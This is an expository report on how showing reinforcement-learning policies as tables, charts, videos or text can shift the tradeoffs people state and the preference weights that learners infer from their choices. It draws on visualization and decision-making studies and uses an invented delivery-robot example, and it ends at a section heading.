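# How the Display Format of Candidate Policies Changes the Tradeoffs People State

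## Candidate policies, stated tradeoffs and four ways to show a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer-controlled agent, such as a robot or a traffic-light controller, by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. Training produces a policy, the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation (or how likely it is to take each one). When the agent's goals conflict, training can produce many policies that balance them differently, and somebody has to pick one. Engineers often treat the policies a person prefers as a measure of how much of one goal that person would give up to gain some of another. The person may have seen the policies as a table of numbers, a chart, a video or a paragraph of text. If the format alone can change which policy the person picks, it can also change the tradeoff that engineers infer.

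Conflicting goals are common in practice. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want more energy but also enough water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. Each goal, or objective, has its own reward, so a policy's average result is a list of numbers with one entry per objective. This list is the objective-value vector:

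$$V(\pi) = E_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \,\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the list of rewards the agent collects at the first step, $r_2$ the list at the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the expectation $E_{\pi}$ averages over the possible runs under policy $\pi$.

For example, a hypothetical delivery robot might take 10 minutes per trip and have 2 near-collisions per 100 trips under policy A, and take 14 minutes and have 0.5 near-collisions under policy B. Ignoring discounting and minus signs, the value vectors are (10, 2) and (14, 0.5). Lower is better for both measures, so A is faster and B is safer. A policy that took 15 minutes and had 2.5 near-collisions would be worse than both on both measures, so the engineers could discard it without consulting anyone.

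One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other available policy dominates. A and B are both on it, so their vectors alone don't determine which is better. Miettinen (2014) notes in *Survey of Methods to Visualize Alternatives in Multiple Criteria Decision Making Problems* that all the options on the front are equally good mathematically, so a human decision maker is needed to find the best one.

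Engineers can try to avoid the question by fixing weights in advance and training the agent on the weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers must then guess both what the real decision makers want and how the weights will affect the agent's behavior. For example, doubling the reward for electricity does not necessarily double the amount produced. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) describes a more flexible approach for trucks, a set of policies that covers many possible weights. Someone still has to supply the weights, though, and few people know offhand how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid a near-collision.

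A weighted sum also cannot represent some reasonable choices. Suppose a policy C takes 13 minutes and has 1.5 near-collisions, so that neither A nor B dominates it. If one near-collision counts as much as $w$ extra minutes, C beats A only when $w$ is above 6 and beats B only when $w$ is below 1, so no weight makes C the best of the three. Yet a manager who accepts at most 13 minutes and at most 1.5 near-collisions would have to pick C.

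The alternative is to show people finished policies and let them choose. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) did this with the city of Amsterdam in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*. They scored 256 simulated traffic-control settings for one of the city's busiest areas on 11 objectives about delays and queues. After they removed the dominated settings, two municipal experts searched the remaining 75 candidates for the best one.

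### The same robot in four formats

The simplest display is a table of the value vectors, which lists 10 minutes and 2 near-collisions per 100 trips for policy A, and 14 minutes and 0.5 near-collisions for policy B. According to *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026), decision makers typically see only these values.

A chart turns numbers into lengths, positions or shapes, so its designer has to decide how long to draw a minute relative to a near-collision. If both objectives share one axis in raw numbers, the gap in minutes (4 units) is more than twice as long as the gap in near-collisions (1.5). Miettinen advises rescaling each objective to its own range when the ranges are very different. If the chart shows only A and B, rescaling makes the two gaps equally long. Both drawings are accurate, but safety looks more important in the second. Some charts also add features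 that correspond to nothing in the data. A star plot, for example, draws each objective as a ray and joins the ends, and Miettinen notes that its shape and area change when the designer reorders the objectives.

A rollout video records one run, which here is a single trip. The viewer can see how the robot moves, how close it passes to people and how hard it brakes, none of which appears in the table. But a few clips show little about how often something happens. If near-collisions fall at random on separate trips, someone who watches five randomly chosen clips of each policy has about an 88% chance of seeing no near-collisions at all, and so no direct evidence of the difference that is obvious in the table. Selecting clips where something goes wrong would make near-collisions look far more common than they are.

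The writer of a description decides what to mention and how precisely. "The robot rarely comes close to hitting anyone" fairly describes both A and B, although A's near-miss rate is four times B's. A description can also include the exact figures, which makes it nearly the same as a table.

### From choices to a tradeoff

An algorithm that learns from choices needs a preference model, a formula that links what people want to what they pick. Some models score a clip by its partial return, the reward collected within it, or by its regret, the reward its decisions lose against the best possible ones. For the robot, average results are enough. Fix the weight on a minute at 1 and let $w$ be the weight on one near-collision per 100 trips. Policy A then scores $-10 - 2w$ and policy B scores $-14 - 0.5w$, so A leads by $4 - 1.5w$. The usual way to turn a lead into a probability is the logistic function,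 $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which gives 50% for a lead of zero and approaches 0% or 100% as the lead grows in either direction:

$$P(A) = \text{logistic}(4 - 1.5w)$$

The learner runs this backwards, from the observed share $p$ of people who choose A to the weight:

$$w = \frac{4 - \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}{1.5}$$

If 60% of people choose A from a table, $w$ is about 2.40, and if 40% choose it from videos, $w$ is about 2.94. These shares, like the robot, are invented. A $w$ of 2.40 means that people would accept 2.40 extra minutes on every trip to have one fewer near-collision per 100 trips, or "2.40 minutes per near-collision" for short. Over 100 trips that is 240 minutes, and people might answer differently if they saw that figure instead.

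The formula also fixes how noisy the answers are, which is easier to overlook. People misread, hesitate and click the wrong button. Dividing the lead by 2 before applying the logistic function models people who have the same weight but whose answers are twice as noisy. A learner that still assumes the original noise will estimate a different weight.

| Invented case | Share choosing A | Weight the learner reports |
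|---|---|---|
| Table | 60% | 2.40 |
| Table, answers twice as noisy | 55% | 2.53 |
| Answers entirely at random | 50% | 2.67 |
| Videos | 40% | 2.94 |

So about a quarter of the apparent difference between table and video could come from less careful answering, even if nobody's preferences changed. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which covers a method that trains AI models from people's choices, states the general rule that choice probabilities reveal only the gap in reward divided by the noise. Multiplying both by the same factor leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so analysts fix the scale by convention. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, set it to 1 but caution that a quantity still exists even if the data cannot identify it.

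A second question helps the learner separate $w$ from noise. Researchers could also ask people to choose between A and a policy D with 16 minutes and 0.25 near-collisions. If $w$ is 2.40, 86% should take A with ordinary noise and 71% with doubled noise. The learner now has two shares and two unknowns, so it can recover 2.40 in both cases. An experiment that compares displays on a single pair of policies has only one share per display, so it cannot separate $w$ from noise.

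### Whether equivalent descriptions give the same answer

Standard theories of rational choice rule out a move from 60% to 40% if only the description has changed. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) divides this requirement in two. Description invariance means that people make the same choice when the options are described in equivalent ways. It concerns what this report calls the display format, the form in which people see a policy. Procedure invariance means that people make the same choice when they are asked in equivalent ways. It concerns the response format, the form in which they answer, such as a choice, a rating or a ranking. The two Amsterdam experts' results varied with the response format. They settled on the same traffic setting when they ranked candidates but on different ones when they compared pairs, though a sample of two is weak evidence.

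A video of a policy is not strictly equivalent to a table of its values, because it can show behaviour that the table leaves out. Mone and colleagues built a small game in which a submarine trades treasure against time and the treasures lie on both sides of its starting point. Two policies can then have nearly the same value vector while one sends the submarine left and the other right. They also rendered policies for a simulated hopping robot and found neighbours on the Pareto front that moved quite differently, one lunging forward with its torso and the other staying more upright. For a simulated running robot, the differences between the policies they selected were hard to see. Somebody who switches from A to B after watching A swerve around pedestrians has learned something that was not in the table, so the switch is not irrational. Comparing a table with a chart of the same numbers is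 therefore a much cleaner test of description invariance than comparing it with a video.

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, found that people often violate invariance by stating different preferences when the same problem is described in equivalent ways. They also found that people respect invariance mainly when they can easily see that it applies. Drawing on this and related work, Slovic argues that when options are complex or unfamiliar, people often construct their preferences while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind, rather than reporting preferences they already had, as the older view assumed.

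In the most relevant experiment in Slovic's review, by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, people compared two highway safety programmes. When asked to choose, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the life-saving programme. This shift came from changing the response format, so it shows only that changing the display format could also alter stated tradeoffs. Slovic also reports that a related inconsistency, between choosing gambles and pricing them, disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which suggests that some constructed preferences become stable with practice.

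O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, challenge the inference that inconsistent answers show constructed preferences. They compare choices between gambles with stated valuations of them, but their reasoning applies to any two noisy measures of one stable preference, including choices made under two display formats. If errors are symmetric, a person who truly prefers A will choose A at least half the time under both measures, however much the noise differs. If one person chose A 60% of the time under one display and 40% under another, that would therefore be evidence that the preference had changed or that the errors were asymmetric.

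In a group, the same move is much weaker evidence that preferences have changed. Suppose half the people truly prefer A and half truly prefer B. With tables, those who prefer A choose it 80% of the time and those who prefer B choose A 40% of the time, which averages 60%. With videos, the figures are 60% and 20%, which averages 40%. Nobody has changed their mind, but the people who prefer A answer more erratically with videos, and the people who prefer B do so with tables.

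When O'Donoghue and colleagues applied their weaker test to 323 earlier experiments, only 20% were clearly incompatible with stable preferences, even under their strictest assumptions. When they used data that linked each subject's choices to the same subject's valuations, and assumed that tastes and noise were normally distributed, they rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groupings. Choices looked more cautious in about half of the groupings, and valuations looked more cautious in the rest. Preferences therefore seem to shift with the question, but group averages are a poor way to detect this.

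### Search, accuracy and the stated tradeoff

A format effect is a difference in answers that the display format causes when the policies are the same. The format can affect how people search, how accurately they read a policy, or which tradeoff they state.

Search hardly matters with two policies but matters a lot with 75, because a person may sort a table by its first column and never reach the lower rows. Miettinen cites experiments in which the arrangement of a graphic affected the order in which people took in information. A person might search very differently in two formats and still choose the same policy, in which case the display has changed the search but not the tradeoff.

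Reading errors are harder to distinguish from tradeoffs, because the learner receives only the choice. Suppose video viewers have the same weight as table readers, 2.40, but come away believing that A has 2.34 near-collisions per 100 trips instead of 2. That small mistake lowers the share choosing A to 40%, and the learner, which uses the true figures, estimates a weight of 2.94. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats human comparisons as measurements filtered by limited attention. It separates them from the judgment people would reach after taking in everything relevant, whereas the standard logistic learner does not.

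The simplest safeguard is to ask people how many minutes and near-collisions they think each policy would produce, as well as which policy they want. If their estimates agree across formats but their choices still imply different weights, that is fairly good evidence that the format affects the stated tradeoff, provided noise cannot explain the difference. The format people read most accurately may also not be the one they find easiest to choose with. In one comparison that Miettinen describes, people answered faster and more accurately with tables than with bar charts or star plots, but found it easiest to rank the alternatives with star plots.

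The response format has to stay constant across display formats. If one group chooses from tables and another rates videos, both the display and the way of answering differ, and the highway result suggests that the way of answering alone could account for a large difference.

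## One set of solutions shown as a table, a heat map and parallel coordinates

*A Comparison of Representations for Discrete Multi-Criteria Decision Problems* (Gettinger, Kiesling and colleagues, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which people searched a set of solutions using a table, a heat map or parallel coordinates (a chart that draws each solution as a line), all showing the same numbers. A second evaluation followed several weeks later. The display considerably changed how people searched, but it did not seem to affect how consistent they were over the longer term. People's opinions of the displays did not always match how they performed with them.

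The experiment comes from decision-support research, not reinforcement learning, but its solutions had the same structure as policies on a Pareto front. Each had one value per objective, and none dominated another.

### How each display draws a policy

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers also measure battery use, and have four policies on the Pareto front:

| Policy | Minutes per trip | Near-collisions per 100 trips | Battery used per trip |
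|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 9% |
| B | 14 | 0.5 | 7% |
| C | 13 | 1.5 | 5% |
| D | 16 | 0.25 | 6% |

People can read exact figures from a table but have to do the comparing themselves. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) describes an experiment by Saket and colleagues that compared tables with four kinds of chart on small datasets. Tables did better than the charts on accuracy, speed and user preference when the task was to find a particular value.

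A heat map keeps the table's grid and colours each cell by its value. Designers usually rescale each column first, so that its best value gets the colour at one end of the scale and its worst the colour at the other. D would then have the best colour for near-collisions and the worst for minutes. People can spot such patterns at a glance, but they can't easily tell from the shades whether D is two or three minutes slower than B.

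Parallel coordinates give each objective its own vertical axis and draw each policy as a line that meets every axis at the policy's value for that objective. If higher means better, the line for A starts at the top of the minutes axis and falls to the bottom of the near-collisions axis, while the line for D rises from bottom to top. The two lines cross because these neighbouring objectives conflict. Conflicts are harder to see between objectives whose axes are far apart, so the order of the axes affects which conflicts are easy to see.

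A scatterplot matrix avoids the problem of axis order by drawing a separate scatterplot for every pair of objectives. Each policy then appears as a dot in every plot, and *Parallel Chords* points out that viewers have to connect those dots in their heads. With the three objectives here, they have to find B in three plots.

These differences grow quickly with the number of solutions and objectives. For the 75 traffic settings and 11 objectives in Amsterdam, a table would hold 825 numbers. Parallel coordinates would need 75 lines and place only 10 of the 55 pairs of objectives side by side. A scatterplot matrix would show all 55 pairs, but with 4,125 dots. Even 50 solutions can be too many for parallel coordinates. *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation* includes an example chart with that many, and its lines are mostly indistinguishable.

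Because of rescaling, how big a difference looks in a heat map or parallel coordinates can depend on which other policies are in the set, and it can change while somebody is removing options. The four policies range from 10 to 16 minutes, so the four-minute gap between A and B takes up two-thirds of the minutes axis. The gap would fill the whole axis if the engineers removed D, and would shrink to a fifth of the axis if they instead added a policy that took 30 minutes. In a table, the entries for A and B would still be 10 and 14.

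### Narrowing the set with thresholds

Few people can compare dozens of options at once. In the experiment by Gettinger and colleagues, participants narrowed the set by placing thresholds on the objectives. A threshold removes every solution that fails to meet it. The person looks at what is left and tightens or loosens the thresholds until one solution seems best.

The order in which people set thresholds can change which policy they choose. Suppose a manager would accept 10 extra minutes per trip to have one fewer near-collision per 100 trips, and doesn't care about battery use. D is then the best policy, and B is a close second. If the manager starts by ruling out anything over 14 minutes, D is eliminated and B is the best remaining policy. Starting instead by ruling out anything above one near-collision eliminates A and C, and the manager picks D over B.

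A learning algorithm that assumes the manager considered all four policies will infer a different weight from each choice. B is the best of the four only if the weight on a near-collision is between 2.67 and 8 minutes, and D only if it is above 8. The manager's weight was 10 in both cases. So a display that leads people to start with minutes could appear to change the tradeoff they state when it changed only how they searched.

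The thresholds are not good evidence of tradeoffs either. Taken literally, a 14-minute limit means that no improvement in safety could justify a fifteenth minute. Most people who set one probably only want to see which policies remain.

The effect on search therefore matters even if people's underlying priorities stay the same. An earlier experiment by members of the same team gives some idea of this effect. *An Experimental Comparison of Two Interactive Visualization Methods for Multicriteria Portfolio Selection* (Kiesling, Gettinger and colleagues, 2011) compared heat maps with parallel coordinates. A portfolio is a combination of items, such as the projects a company decides to fund. Participants searched the portfolios on the Pareto front for the one they liked best.

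People who used parallel coordinates explored the portfolios more than the other group did. They also found the method easier, felt that the task took less effort and experienced less decisional conflict (roughly, feeling torn about what to choose). The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. Participants' decision-making styles strongly influenced what they thought of the displays, so the average result may be a poor guide to which display suits a particular engineer or city official.

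More exploration is plausibly good here, because a manager who loosens the 14-minute limit to see what happens will discover D. But people can explore more without choosing better, and researchers need a definition of a good choice to find out whether they did.

### Judging choices that have no correct answer

Cibulski and Bruckner (2025) note that most decisions have no formal definition of correctness, and so no definite best solution. Choosing among policies on a Pareto front is a clear example. Experimenters therefore use substitutes for correctness, and some studies appear to disagree because they chose different substitutes.

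Kiesling and colleagues measured participants' effort, how they converged on a choice, how they structured their search, and their opinions. These measures don't require a right answer and are useful for deciding which display to build into a tool. But someone can search efficiently, feel confident and still choose a policy that conflicts with their priorities.

The second evaluation in the 2013 experiment lets researchers apply a more demanding standard, whether people's judgments hold up weeks later. Researchers don't need to know anyone's weights to use this test, and it also catches choices people made on a whim. The null result on long-term consistency is therefore mildly reassuring, since a display that led to many careless or confused choices should have made people less consistent.

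Consistency over time is weak evidence about tradeoffs, though. If everyone who used a table chose A both times and everyone who used a heat map chose B both times, both groups would be consistent, but their stated tradeoffs would differ.

*Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids* instead uses people's understanding of the tradeoffs between objectives as a stand-in for sensible decisions. The experiment compared a plain table with parallel coordinates and with an adapted self-organising map, which places similar solutions near each other on a grid. Parallel coordinates were more effective than the table.

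This is the clearest advantage for a chart in any of these experiments, but "tradeoff" here means the rate at which the available policies exchange time for safety, which people can read correctly or incorrectly. Moving from A to B adds 4 minutes and avoids 1.5 near-collisions, or 2.67 minutes for each one avoided. Someone who reads the 2.67 correctly from a chart may still think avoiding a near-collision is worth far more or far less than 2.67 minutes. So the result is good evidence that format affects accuracy, but it provides little evidence about the tradeoffs people state.

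### Checking choices against people's own priorities

The most direct approach is to ask people what matters to them and then check whether they chose accordingly. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, did this for tables, parallel coordinates and scatterplot matrices. Participants first completed simple reading tasks to confirm that they understood the displays, then chose holiday packages. The researchers measured the accuracy of each choice by how closely it matched the participant's self-reported preferences for the attributes of a holiday.

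The three displays performed similarly on most measures. Tables had a slight advantage, mainly because people decided faster with them. Dimara and colleagues suggest using speed as a tie-breaker when displays lead to similarly accurate decisions. They also found signs that indirect measures of people's confidence in their choices distinguish displays better than asking people directly.

The reading tasks produced a somewhat different ranking. According to the *Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task*, parallel coordinates had the highest accuracy for looking up values in this comparison, whereas tables had done best in the experiment by Saket and colleagues. The survey also reports that tables led to faster and more accurate decisions in both experiments, which is more favourable to tables than the conclusion Dimara and colleagues drew. Either way, the display that worked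 best for reading single values did not lead to clearly better choices.

The training also limits how widely the null result applies. Before making any choices, participants had shown they could read the displays. An official who sees parallel coordinates for the first time in a meeting may well misread them, and this experiment was not designed to measure such errors.

How well the consistency check works depends on how precisely people can state their priorities. Oral, Chawla and colleagues (2024), in *From Information to Choice*, give an example that happens to illustrate the difficulty. A city planner scores a new highway and better public transport on three criteria:

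| Criterion | Weight | New highway | Public transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact | 0.50 | 3 | 7 |
| Cost | 0.30 | 8 | 5 |
| Traffic congestion | 0.20 | 9 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 5.7 | 6.2 |

Public transport wins with these weights. It leads by 4 points on the environment and trails by 3 on each of the other criteria. If $e$ is the weight on the environment and the weights add up to 1, its overall lead is

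$$4e - 3(1 - e) = 7e - 3,$$

so it wins only when $e$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Now suppose that researchers only ask the planner to rank the criteria, and the planner puts the environment first. This is compatible with any weight above one-third, so the researchers can't tell whether choosing the highway would be a mistake. A planner who can state a weight of 0.50 gives them a clear answer, provided that the number means something to the planner.

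Cibulski, Mertz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Decision Support*, tested whether this kind of imprecision might explain the earlier null result. Their preregistered study compared tables with parallel coordinates, using 548 participants. One condition repeated the earlier experiment's simple preference questions with many more people, and performance with the two displays was again comparable. Two other conditions let participants express their preferences in more detail. Some extra detail seemed to make the measure more sensitive to differences between the displays, but adding still more had no clear further benefit.

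Cibulski and colleagues describe the original findings as inconclusive, which is more accurate than calling the displays equally good. Their replication makes it less likely that tables and parallel coordinates differ greatly in consistency, at least for tasks like this one. Smaller differences could have gone unnoticed because the questions were so simple.

### More options, more objectives and four chart types

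In *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) asked participants to select the "optimal option" using scatterplot matrices, parallel coordinates, heat maps and radar charts (also called star plots). They varied both the number of options and the number of objectives.

They graded the answers both by the rank of the chosen policy and by its score. In the robot example, for the manager who would trade 10 minutes for a near-collision, D is the best policy, B is worse by the equivalent of half a minute and C is worse by 9.5 minutes. By rank, the step from D to B looks as large as the step from B to C, whereas by score, choosing B is almost as good as choosing D and choosing C is a serious mistake.

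Both measures need a rule for combining the objectives. If researchers supply the rule, the task has a correct answer, and the results show how well people can apply someone else's priorities with a given chart. If participants supply the rule, the results depend on self-reports, as they did in the holiday experiment. Neither version measures how a chart might change the priorities themselves.

People were faster with heat maps, but no chart type had a strong advantage in accuracy. The evidence on complexity was mixed. Participants who often used charts did better, which suggests that training could help.

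Dy and colleagues found signs of a limit on how many objectives people considered. In the Amsterdam problem, a person might attend to five of the 11 objectives and ignore the rest. An algorithm that learned from that person's choices would estimate a weight near zero for the other six, even if the person cared about them a great deal and had simply run out of attention. If one display drew attention to the first five columns and another to a different five, the estimated weights could differ a lot without any change in what people value.

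### Charts that people like

The mismatch Gettinger and colleagues found between opinions and performance is a good reason to be careful with studies that only ask people which chart they prefer. One such study, Tezcan's bachelor's thesis *RL4Water* (2024), concerns reinforcement learning. Tezcan showed 16 computer science students six charts of water-management policies for the Nile. The policies traded off Ethiopia's hydroelectric power against water shortages in Sudan and Egypt and the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam.

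The students rated each chart's clarity and usefulness from 1 to 5. Stacked bar charts had the highest average for clarity, at 4.25, and parallel coordinates had the highest for usefulness, at 4. An interactive spider plot (another name for a star plot) had the lowest average on both, at about 2.6 and 2.7. The students had to run the spider plot program on their own computers, and some had trouble with it, which may have lowered the plot's ratings.

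The charts also did not all show the same solutions. For the heat map and the stacked bars, Tezcan grouped similar policies and plotted each group's average, while other charts showed every policy. An average may not match what any available policy can achieve, so a decision maker could choose an option that doesn't exist.

The stacked bars were also confusing because they added up rescaled values for objectives where more is better, such as energy, and objectives where less is better, such as water shortages, so a tall bar could mean a good policy or a bad one. Four of the students' suggestions mentioned this confusion, yet the students rated this chart clearest. No student chose a policy, so the thesis has no evidence about stated tradeoffs. Its ratings suggest only that a small group of students disliked one spider plot.

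### Whether the displays changed people's tradeoffs

In these experiments, the best-supported effect of display format is on how people search, although much of the evidence comes from one research team. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Parallel coordinates helped people understand how objectives conflict, but no display consistently led to choices that fitted people's priorities better. It is much less clear whether charts change the tradeoffs people state, because how well a choice fits someone's priorities is different from the weight a learner would infer.

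The evenly split group from the previous section shows why. Suppose that among 100 such people, 10 who should choose A pick B with a table, and 10 who should choose B pick A with a chart. With each display, 90 people choose the option they should, so their accuracy is the same. But 40 people choose A with the table and 60 with the chart, so the learner would again estimate weights of 2.94 and 2.40.

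This example works only if the displays mislead people equally often in opposite directions, which is unlikely. A more likely problem is that only one display pushes people towards a particular objective. If everyone chose correctly with the table and the chart led 20 of the 100 to switch from B to A, consistency would fall from 100% to 80%. A drop that large should have been noticeable in the study with 548 participants, unless its measure was very insensitive. So the null results are some evidence against a large, one-sided effect.

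Self-reports would be stronger evidence if people always had fixed priorities to report. If people construct their preferences while they answer, as Slovic argues, then someone who has just studied a chart that makes safety look important may both report caring more about safety and choose the safer policy. The choice would match the self-report even though the display had shifted both. Asking about priorities before people see any display would reduce this problem, but they would be answering about options they know nothing about yet.

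Small effects would be hard to find even with a better measure. An experiment with a single pair of policies needs nearly 100 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 40% in the share choosing A, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 55% to 50% takes about 1,560 people per display, and a drop of that size changes the estimated weight only from 2.53 to 2.67. A 5% error in the weight might not matter for choosing between four robots, but it could if engineers use the weight to train many more policies.

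On this evidence, the claim that charts change stated tradeoffs is plausible but unproven for displays of the same numbers.

### When each answer determines the next options

The solution sets discussed so far are fixed, so a person who overlooks a good option can still go back and find it. In interactive multiobjective optimization, the person describes the kind of result they want, an algorithm computes one or more solutions that come close, and the person revises the request after seeing them. In reinforcement learning, each round could involve training new policies.

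In one common approach, the person gives a target value for each objective. When lower values are better, the algorithm can look for the policy with the smallest worst shortfall:

$$\text{shortfall}(\pi) = \max_i \frac{f_i(\pi) - q_i}{s_i}$$

Here $f_i(\pi)$ is the policy's result on objective $i$, $q_i$ is the target, and $s_i$ is the range of that objective. Scaling by $s_i$ makes minutes and near-collisions comparable.

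Suppose the manager ignores battery use and asks for 12 minutes and 1 near-collision. The shortfalls are 0.29 for C, 0.33 for B, 0.57 for A and 0.67 for D, so the algorithm returns C. If the manager asks for 11 minutes and 1.5 near-collisions instead, A has the smallest shortfall. A display that makes speed a little more prominent could easily shift the first request by that much. The next round would then start from A instead of C, and the manager might never see the options near C.

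People also use the early rounds to learn what is possible, and their requests can change sharply as they learn. An algorithm that estimates one fixed weight by counting every request equally will count some of this exploration as preference.

Comparing whole interactive methods does not isolate the effect of the display, because people answer different questions in each method. In the reference point method, they give target values. In NIMBUS, they sort objectives into those that should improve, those that are acceptable and those that may get worse. E-NAUTILUS starts from a poor solution and improves every objective at once, so people don't have to sacrifice anything. If users of two methods end up with different solutions, the response format may be the reason.

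In *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems* (Oprean, Spence and colleagues, 2019), people made nine increasingly complex decisions using diagrams of the available tradeoffs. Interactivity and the context given for the problem each influenced how well people could navigate the diagrams. An experiment that compares an interactive chart with a static table would therefore not separate the effect of the chart from the effect of interactivity.

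Some newer methods try to keep people from missing good solutions when they search narrowly. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference* (2025) presents Active-MoSH, which lets people narrow the Pareto front by setting hard and soft bounds. A second component checks for high-value solutions that people may have overlooked because of their earlier feedback. For the manager with the 14-minute limit, a check like this could bring up D and prompt the manager to reconsider.

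In a user study where people selected AI-generated images, the results supported the claims that the method improves convergence, trust and people's ability to express their preferences. This is encouraging, but people can judge an image by looking at it, whereas they know a policy mostly through the display they are given. Faster convergence is also less useful if the display has already led the search towards the wrong region.

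Researchers could separate these possibilities by keeping the algorithm and the questions the same and randomly assigning only the display. They could then combine the policies each group chose into one shortlist and show it to everyone as the same table. If people's choices converge, the original displays probably affected which policies they found or how they read them. If the groups still disagree, their tradeoffs may have shifted, although some people will stick with a policy because they chose it before.

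## An inferior option shown in tables, bar charts and scatterplots

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers ask people to choose between policy A (10 minutes per trip and 2 near-collisions per 100 trips) and policy B (14 minutes and 0.5 near-collisions). They then add policy E (14 minutes and 1 near-collision). B dominates E because it is just as fast and safer, but A doesn't dominate E because A is faster but less safe. Nobody has a good reason to pick E, and A and B haven't changed, but adding an option like E tends to draw people towards B. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, or attraction effect, with E as the decoy, B as the target and A as the competitor.

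Standard theories of choice rule this out, since adding an option can make people choose B less often but shouldn't make them choose it more often. The logistic learner makes the stronger assumption that the ratio of A choices to B choices depends only on A's lead, $4 - 1.5w$. If E changes that ratio, the learner will estimate a different weight on near-collisions.

Engineers can remove dominated policies before showing anyone the options, as the Amsterdam researchers did, but some decoys will remain. If E used only 4% of the battery per trip, less than any other policy, it would be on the Pareto front and so would not be removed. Someone who ignored the battery would still see E as a worse version of B.

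Decoys are also useful for comparing displays. E should make no difference regardless of people's priorities, so researchers can measure its effect in a table and in a chart without knowing those priorities.

### Five displays and four purchases

Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects*, ran this comparison online with five displays: a table, two bar charts, a scatterplot and parallel coordinates. The bars for the two attributes were on the same side in one bar chart and pointed in opposite directions from a central axis in the other. Each participant saw only one display, either always with a decoy or always without one.

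Jeong and colleagues recruited 576 people and kept about 469. Most of those excluded had failed an easy question about gym memberships. Each participant made four choices, about a magazine subscription, a streaming service, a coffee gift card and a phone data plan. For the magazine, the competitor was 21 issues for $59, the target was 52 issues for $125, and the decoy was 42 issues for the same $125.

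People picked the decoy about 9% of the time when it was available, and Jeong and colleagues left those choices out of their tests. Among the rest, the target's share rose from 53.8% without a decoy to 64.8% with one. If E had the same effect on choices between A and B, the learner's estimate would rise from 2.77 to 3.07 minutes per near-collision. In the study, the decoy's effect was statistically significant in three of the four scenarios but not for the phone plan (p = 0.116), perhaps because many people already knew how much data they wanted.

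The table below leaves out decoy choices when it gives the target's share.

| Display | Target's share, no decoy | Target's share, decoy present | Rise in points | Chose the decoy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 54.7% | 75.8% | 21.1 | 10.5% | below 0.001 |
| One-sided bars | 55.7% | 64.9% | 9.2 | 7.4% | 0.077 |
| Two-sided bars | 57.7% | 62.0% | 4.3 | 9.8% | 0.390 |
| Scatterplot | 48.4% | 60.5% | 12.1 | 14.6% | 0.020 |
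| Parallel coordinates | 49.5% | 60.4% | 10.9 | 4.0% | 0.039 |

### Whether the displays differed

Jeong and colleagues concluded that both kinds of bar chart prevented the decoy effect, because the effect was not significant with either. This doesn't follow, because the rise was nearly the same with one-sided bars (9.2 points) as with parallel coordinates (10.9 points), even though only the latter was significant at the usual 5% threshold.

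To show that displays differ in their effects, researchers have to test the difference between those effects, which is called an interaction test. Jeong and colleagues tested each display separately and reported no interaction test, but their percentages are detailed enough for a rough one. If the ten groups were about equal in size and every choice was independent, the p-value for any difference among the five displays is about 0.2. For the four charts alone it is about 0.75, so there is almost no reason to think that bars did better than scatterplots or parallel coordinates. Each person made four choices, so even these p-values are probably too low.

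The effect was stronger with the table than with the four charts combined (p-value about 0.02), but this comparison was chosen after seeing the data, so it is only tentative evidence that charts weaken the effect.

The result for scatterplots also depends on whether researchers count people who chose the decoy. If they count every choice, the target's share with scatterplots rose only from 48.4% to 51.7%, a smaller rise than with one-sided bars (55.7% to 60.1%). People who choose a dominated option have probably misread the chart or answered carelessly. Some participants said the scatterplot was unhelpful, and one ignored it because it made little sense. So scatterplots may have affected accuracy as well as preferences.

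Jeong and colleagues suggest that bars helped because they make a ratio visible. Many participants said they compared unit prices, which in the magazine example were $2.81 per issue for the competitor, $2.40 for the target and $2.98 for the decoy. With bars, people could judge the ratio by eye, and one participant described dividing the length of one coloured bar by the other. But the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. They had expected parallel coordinates to work best, because the slope of a line could also convey the ratio.

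This explanation also fits the other numbers poorly. The target had the lowest unit price in all four scenarios. If bars made that easy to see, people should have chosen the target more often with bars even without a decoy. They chose it 56% to 58% of the time with bars, compared with 55% with the table.

Even if the explanation is right, it may not apply to choosing policies. Dividing a price by a number of issues gives a useful figure because people want a lower price and more issues. With minutes and near-collisions, people want less of both, so dividing them, which gives 5 for A and 28 for B, doesn't show which policy is better.

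### Scatterplots with three options and with many

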